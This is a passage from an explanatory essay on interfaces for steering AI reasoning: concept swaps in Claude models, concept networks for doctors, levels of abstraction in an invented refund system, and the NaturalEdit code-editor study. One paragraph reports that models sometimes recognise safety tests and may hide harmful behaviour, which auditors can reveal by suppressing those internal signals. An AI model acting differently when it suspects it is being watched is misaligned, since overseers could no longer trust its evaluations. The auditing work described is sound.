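Across 50 prompts with one unspoken step like this, the swap produced the intended answer in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the unspoken word worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer itself. This suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to produce the number of legs, rather than that the swap worked only because the representation of "spider" already contained part of the one for "8".

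A single swap can also change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the ones for China. Of 192 such swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 gave the intended answer, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps involving countries worked best, and those involving numbers worked worst.

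### A visible word that changes nothing

The word list doesn't always show which tasks an edit will change, a serious weakness if users are to control the model with it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish, and the lens showed the word "Spanish" whatever the task was. When they swapped it for "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage with the same swap, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

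The list can also miss information that the model uses. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in roughly the right place, but the line length appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked about it. The lens also covers only words that are single tokens, and the part of the internal state it can describe never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in that state. Even so, the model relied mostly on this small part in the reasoning tasks.

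Wang and colleagues studied concepts shared between direct and reasoned answers and similarly found that seeing a concept is not enough to know that it matters. When the overlap was large, the shared concepts were only 8% more likely to have a strong effect on the answer. An editor that shows internal concepts should therefore test each one with an intervention before offering it as a control.

Written reasoning changes what there is to edit inside the model. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active words in the lens, Sonnet 4.5 lost much less of its ability to solve school mathematics problems if it could write out its steps. They think the written text then holds intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep internally. A user of a model that writes out its steps may need to correct both those steps and the model's internal state.

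### Swapping a concept or typing an instruction

Someone who wants to know about ants can type "ants". For most requests, prompting is easier than changing a model's activations, and it doesn't require access to them.

Typed instructions also affect the same internal state. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" became the top word in the lens. But instructions were less reliable at keeping a concept out. Telling the model to ignore something made it more active than not mentioning it, though less active than telling the model to think about it. Removing a concept directly could therefore be useful when naming it in a prompt would make it more active.

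### Who can use these controls?

So far, these internal controls for language models mainly serve researchers, rather than users trying to get the spreadsheet they want. Gurnee and colleagues used their lens to look for problems in safety tests. It sometimes showed words like "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. Suppressing these words could bring out otherwise hidden harmful behaviour, which is valuable to an auditor.

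Better software is making the tools more accessible. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents a library for finding circuits of features, which works with the website Neuronpedia so that people other than developers can use it. These users don't need to program, but they still have to work out what the features mean. People who use a commercial model through a chat window also can't access its activations unless the company provides a way.

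Doctors and birdwatchers are more plausible users of concept-based controls because they already know the concepts. But none of the experiments above gave the controls to ordinary users. Koh and colleagues think a radiologist working with a concept network might do better than either alone, though they say showing this would take careful studies with people.

Those studies should include a group of doctors who can only replace the network's final answer. Laguna and colleagues point out that a specialist could always do that, but argue that correcting a concept helps when the doctor can see the findings but doesn't know how they combine. If the doctor already knows, changing the answer directly is quicker.

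## Which level of abstraction lets people control how an AI solves a problem?

*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the paper that introduced surrogate processes, argues that users can often have meaningful control without the low-level details. A doctor who corrects "fluid in the lungs" doesn't need to know which activations will change. This doesn't settle which level of detail users do need.

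### One task at four levels

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to handle refund requests. It reads each customer's email, then pays the refund, refuses it or passes the request to staff. The shop wants to refund customers who write within 30 days of delivery, and anyone whose goods arrived damaged, however late they report it.

The system has three faults. It counts the 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date. It refuses late requests before checking for damage. It is more likely to classify an email as a report of damage if the customer sounds angry. The example and its reading times are invented.

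| Level | What the user reads | Faults they could see | Changes they could make | Time to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Pay valid requests promptly and refuse the rest" | A wrong aim, such as paying as little as possible | Favour regular customers | 5 seconds |
| Rules | "Pay if the request comes within 30 days", "Pay if the item arrived damaged" and ten more | A missing rule or a wrong number | Raise 30 days to 45 | 1 minute |
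| Ordered steps | "Look up the order date", "If more than 30 days have passed, refuse", "Check for damage" and so on | The wrong date, and a damage check that comes too late | Use the delivery date, or check for damage first | 5 minutes |
| Network activity | Thousands of features active on one email | A feature for anger that makes "damaged" more likely | Weaken that feature | Hours, for a specialist |

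The rules look right even though the system is wrong, but the steps reveal two faults. "Within 30 days" leaves out when the count starts, and the rule about damage is false for late requests.

An employee could discover that anger affects the decision by rewriting an angry email in calm words and checking whether the decision changes, although only the network activity could show how anger affects it. The shop could then have the system put every email into neutral language before judging it. This supports Terry and colleagues' claim, because people can sometimes detect and repair a low-level fault without low-level controls. But the employee has to suspect that anger matters, and a specialist looking at the network might find an influence nobody had thought to test.

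### Three conditions for a useful level

This example and the evidence from spreadsheets, agents and networks suggest three conditions for a level of abstraction that gives people control. No single study proposes or tests all three together.

- The user can express the change they want.
- The change has the effect they predict.
- Checking the result costs less than doing the task by hand.

An edit can be easy to express at a given level of abstraction but not produce the behavior the user wants. In Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment, changing "locked" to "unlocked" in an agent's reasoning never led the agent to move the file.

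How much time checking saves depends on how often the system does the task. Suppose the shop gets 200 requests a day, and an employee needs two minutes to decide each one by hand, or 400 minutes in total. Reading the steps once and checking 20 decisions by hand would take 45 minutes. Reading what the system did for every request, at a minute and a half each, would take 300 minutes and save only a quarter of the time. If there were one request, the five minutes spent reading the steps would be longer than the two needed to decide it by hand.

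*Delegation and transparency* (Miller, 2014) argues that automation usually can't save people mental work if they have to follow everything it does and why. Programmers have run into the same limit. *What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?* (Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) collected accounts of early AI coding tools from blogs and an online forum. Some programmers accepted only very short suggestions because checking longer ones took more effort than it saved. Current models write far more code at a time, so there is more to check, although less of it is likely to be wrong.

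### Phrasing a request at the right level

Programmers, like spreadsheet users, have to search for a phrasing that works, a problem that Sarkar and colleagues call fuzzy abstraction matching. For example, when one programmer asked the coding assistant Copilot to "binarize" a list of values, it wrote the wrong code. It succeeded when the programmer asked it to turn one value into 1 and the other into 0.

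Users of a conventional programming language know roughly how detailed to be because it accepts only a narrow range of instructions. A language model accepts anything from a short description of an entire application to pseudocode for every step. Sarkar and colleagues think this wider range makes it easier to get started but harder to become fully productive. Adding detail can help, but a user who has to spell out every step is effectively programming, in what one commenter called a "very inefficient programming language".

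Newer models handle vague requests much better, but a request can still have several reasonable meanings. If an employee types "be fair to people whose parcels came late", the model could count the return deadline from the delivery date or extend it by a few days. The employee would need to see the rules or steps to know which option the model had chosen.

Abstraction matching also assumes that the user knows what they want. Sarkar and colleagues exclude exploratory programming, where the goal is still unclear. Benk and Sokol address this situation in a position paper that distinguishes three kinds of help an AI can give: choosing an option, choosing a strategy for deciding, and working out which goals and criteria matter. In the shop, the AI might help decide whether to pay one customer, whether to use fixed rules at all, and whether preventing fraud matters more than keeping customers.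 Even if the software clearly displays a 30-day limit, a manager who is undecided about fraud and customer loyalty can't tell whether that limit is good.

### Do the model's categories match the user's?

An edit can also fail because the model groups things differently from the user. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure how closely a model's confusions follow a human hierarchy of concepts. Terry and colleagues cite it when they explain the Process Gulf.

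The method starts with a hierarchy in which, for example, "oak" and "maple" both belong to "trees". The model gives each possible answer a probability, and the software adds up the probabilities within each group. If the model is unsure only about the species, its uncertainty disappears at the level of "trees". The researchers call the average reduction in uncertainty the abstraction match:

$$M(l_g,l_h)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\bigl[H(V_{i,h})-H(V_{i,g})\bigr],\qquad H(V)=-\sum_{v\in V}v\log v$$

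- $D$ is the set of images or other inputs.
- $l_h$ is the more specific level of the hierarchy, and $l_g$ is the more general one.
- $V_{i,h}$ and $V_{i,g}$ are the model's probabilities for input $i$ at those two levels.
- $H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one concept has all the probability.

Boggust and colleagues compare three images where the model split its probability roughly 60/20/20 among three answers. The table shows the calculation for an exact split, assuming that "shark" gets the 60% in the second row. The hierarchy puts sharks under fish, and whales and dolphins under aquatic mammals.

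| The model's three answers | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty about the group | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of tree | 1.37 bits | 0 bits | 100% |
| Shark, whale, dolphin | 1.37 bits | 0.97 bits | 29% |
| Three things from different groups | 1.37 bits | 1.37 bits | 0% |

The researchers applied the method to a small image classifier that labeled 67.7% of test images correctly. For pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, grouping those labels as "people" resolved 74% of the model's uncertainty, but groups such as "medium mammals" matched its confusions poorly. The model was confident in either one answer or one group in nearly half of all cases, but these cases included only 18% of its mistakes. Most of its mistakes therefore involved confusion between groups, not just between similar things within a group.

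"People" is probably a safer term than "medium mammals" in a surrogate for this classifier. But a poor match can also result from flaws in the hierarchy. The dataset puts exactly five categories in every group, which splits vehicles into two arbitrary groups. Sharks and whales also look alike in tiny photographs, so Boggust and colleagues suggest basing the hierarchy on appearance if biology doesn't matter for the task.

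The method uses only outputs, so it can't test faithfulness, but it is an easy way to flag terms whose meaning may differ between users and the model.

A language model researcher interviewed by Boggust and colleagues suggested using the hierarchy to have the model give the most specific answer that reaches a set level of confidence. In one case, this could have replaced the wrong profession "magician" with the correct but broader "artist". Similarly, a surrogate could include a step that checks for "damage" if the model can't reliably tell breakage in the post from a manufacturing fault.

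### Lessons from supervising machines

Engineers faced the question of levels long before language models. In the 1980s, the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen described systems such as power plants at five levels, which he called an abstraction hierarchy. From top to bottom, the levels are the plant's purpose, its flows of energy and material, general functions such as cooling, pieces of equipment, and their physical form. An operator can move down a level to see how the plant does something, or up a level to see why. If a pump fails, the operator can move up to see which function is at risk, then down again to find other equipment that could perform it.

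The refund system's steps would be more useful if they were similarly linked to their purposes. An employee who sees only "Look up the order date" may have no reason to object, but one who also sees that this step is meant to give customers 30 days with their purchase will notice that the system should use the delivery date.

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman applied the idea of levels to giving instructions. In their delegation interfaces, the operator and the automation share a model that divides the task into smaller and smaller parts, and the operator chooses how much to specify. Miller and Parasuraman compare this to a sports team's playbook. A coach can quickly call a play by name, or take longer and change how the players carry it out. Their prototype planned missions for uncrewed aircraft.

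In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple delegation interface in three experiments. People supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an opponent with as many robots. They controlled the robots by choosing automated plays, setting points along the robots' routes, or both. Having both options improved performance, but the benefit was somewhat smaller with more robots, possibly because choosing how to instruct each robot adds to the operator's work.

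These robots had a fixed set of plays, so an operator could learn what each one did. A language model may carry out the same instruction differently each time, which makes the effect of a high-level command harder to predict.

### An adjustable description of code

*NaturalEdit* tests adjustable levels of abstraction in a code editor extension that uses a language model to describe code as an overview, as a procedure or line by line. Developers can switch between these levels with a slider and choose paragraphs or bullet points. Pointing at part of a description highlights the matching code.

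To change the code, the developer can type a rough instruction. The model first proposes a change to the description, which the developer can correct or approve. This lets the developer catch a misunderstanding before it reaches the code. For example, when one participant asked for the "best" score on a measure, the model changed this to "highest" in the proposed description. After the developer's review, the model rewrites the code and marks what has changed in a new description.

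Twenty developers each used the tool and a simpler version for comparison, with 25 minutes for a task in each. The simpler version had one fixed paragraph of medium detail, no links to the code, and no help with rewriting the description. One task involved a website showing share prices, and the other involved a program that predicts basketball awards.

| Measure | NaturalEdit | Simpler version |
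|---|---|---|
| Correct work | 95.0% | 81.7% |
| Average time | 20.9 minutes | 19.3 minutes |
| Changes made through the description | 72 of 104 | 16 of 111 |
| Understanding of the original code (median self-rating, out of 7) | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Sense of control (median self-rating, out of 7) | 6 | 5 |

The differences in the two ratings were statistically significant, but the differences in time and mental workload were not. The paper reports no significance test for correctness. If the three parts of each task counted equally, the percentages correspond to 57 and 49 correct parts out of 60, a difference that is encouraging but not large.

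The developers used different levels for different purposes. Some liked to start with a coarse description, though they rarely switched to the overview, perhaps because the default procedure was already short enough. For editing, they generally preferred the most detailed description, and some felt that changes at that level were less likely to affect other parts of the code. When they could judge a change on screen, such as a new chart colour, they often skipped the description and gave a direct instruction. They relied on the description more for calculations, where a plausible result could still be wrong.

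The study can't show how much the slider itself helped, because the simpler version also lacked the links and the help with rewriting. The developers may also have trusted the descriptions too readily. In 58 of 79 cases, they approved the model's proposed description without editing it, and the researchers didn't measure how often those proposals misrepresented the instruction.

In a separate test on programming benchmarks, code edited through a description scored 1.9% lower on average than code edited directly from the instruction, and 9.0% lower at worst. Most of the additional errors arose when the description omitted or simplified something important, such as a boundary condition. Using a description raised scores slightly when instructions were brief and vague, but lowered them by about 4.5% when instructions were detailed. Someone who already knows exactly what to change may therefore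 do better without a description.

### One level or several?

A single level is easier to learn, and the user always knows where to make a change. Extra controls also may not help. When He and colleagues gave people more ways to edit an agent's plan, they found no sign that this improved accuracy. But users with only one level can miss faults, because, as the refund example shows, a fault that is obvious in the steps can be invisible in the rules.

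Several levels have to stay consistent after an edit. If an employee changes 30 days to 45 in the rules, the software must also change the step that refuses late requests. An edit to the steps can be harder to interpret. If the employee deletes the damage check, they may want to stop paying for damaged goods, or they may think the check is redundant. The reason isn't clear from the deletion, so the software should prompt the employee to choose whether to remove the rule about damage as well.

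NaturalEdit handles part of this problem by treating the code as correct whenever the developer edits it directly. It links each part of a description to code using the code's position in the program's structure, so adding a blank line doesn't break the link. If it can no longer find the linked code, it marks the description as outdated. But an edit could still make the description false without breaking the link.

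Rewriting descriptions after every edit keeps them current, but it can also make important changes harder to notice. Two experts rated how well NaturalEdit's change markings drew attention to important changes. The most detailed paragraphs scored lowest, at 3.75 out of 5, partly because they had so many small changes in wording.

For many users, the best compromise is probably to edit at one level and check the result at a more detailed one. No one then has to work out what an edit to a step means for the rules. This approach would also be enough to correct two of the refund system's faults. After seeing in the steps that the system uses the order date, the employee can change the rule to "within 30 days of delivery" and add "however late the request" to the rule about damage. They can then open the steps again to see whether both corrections took effect.
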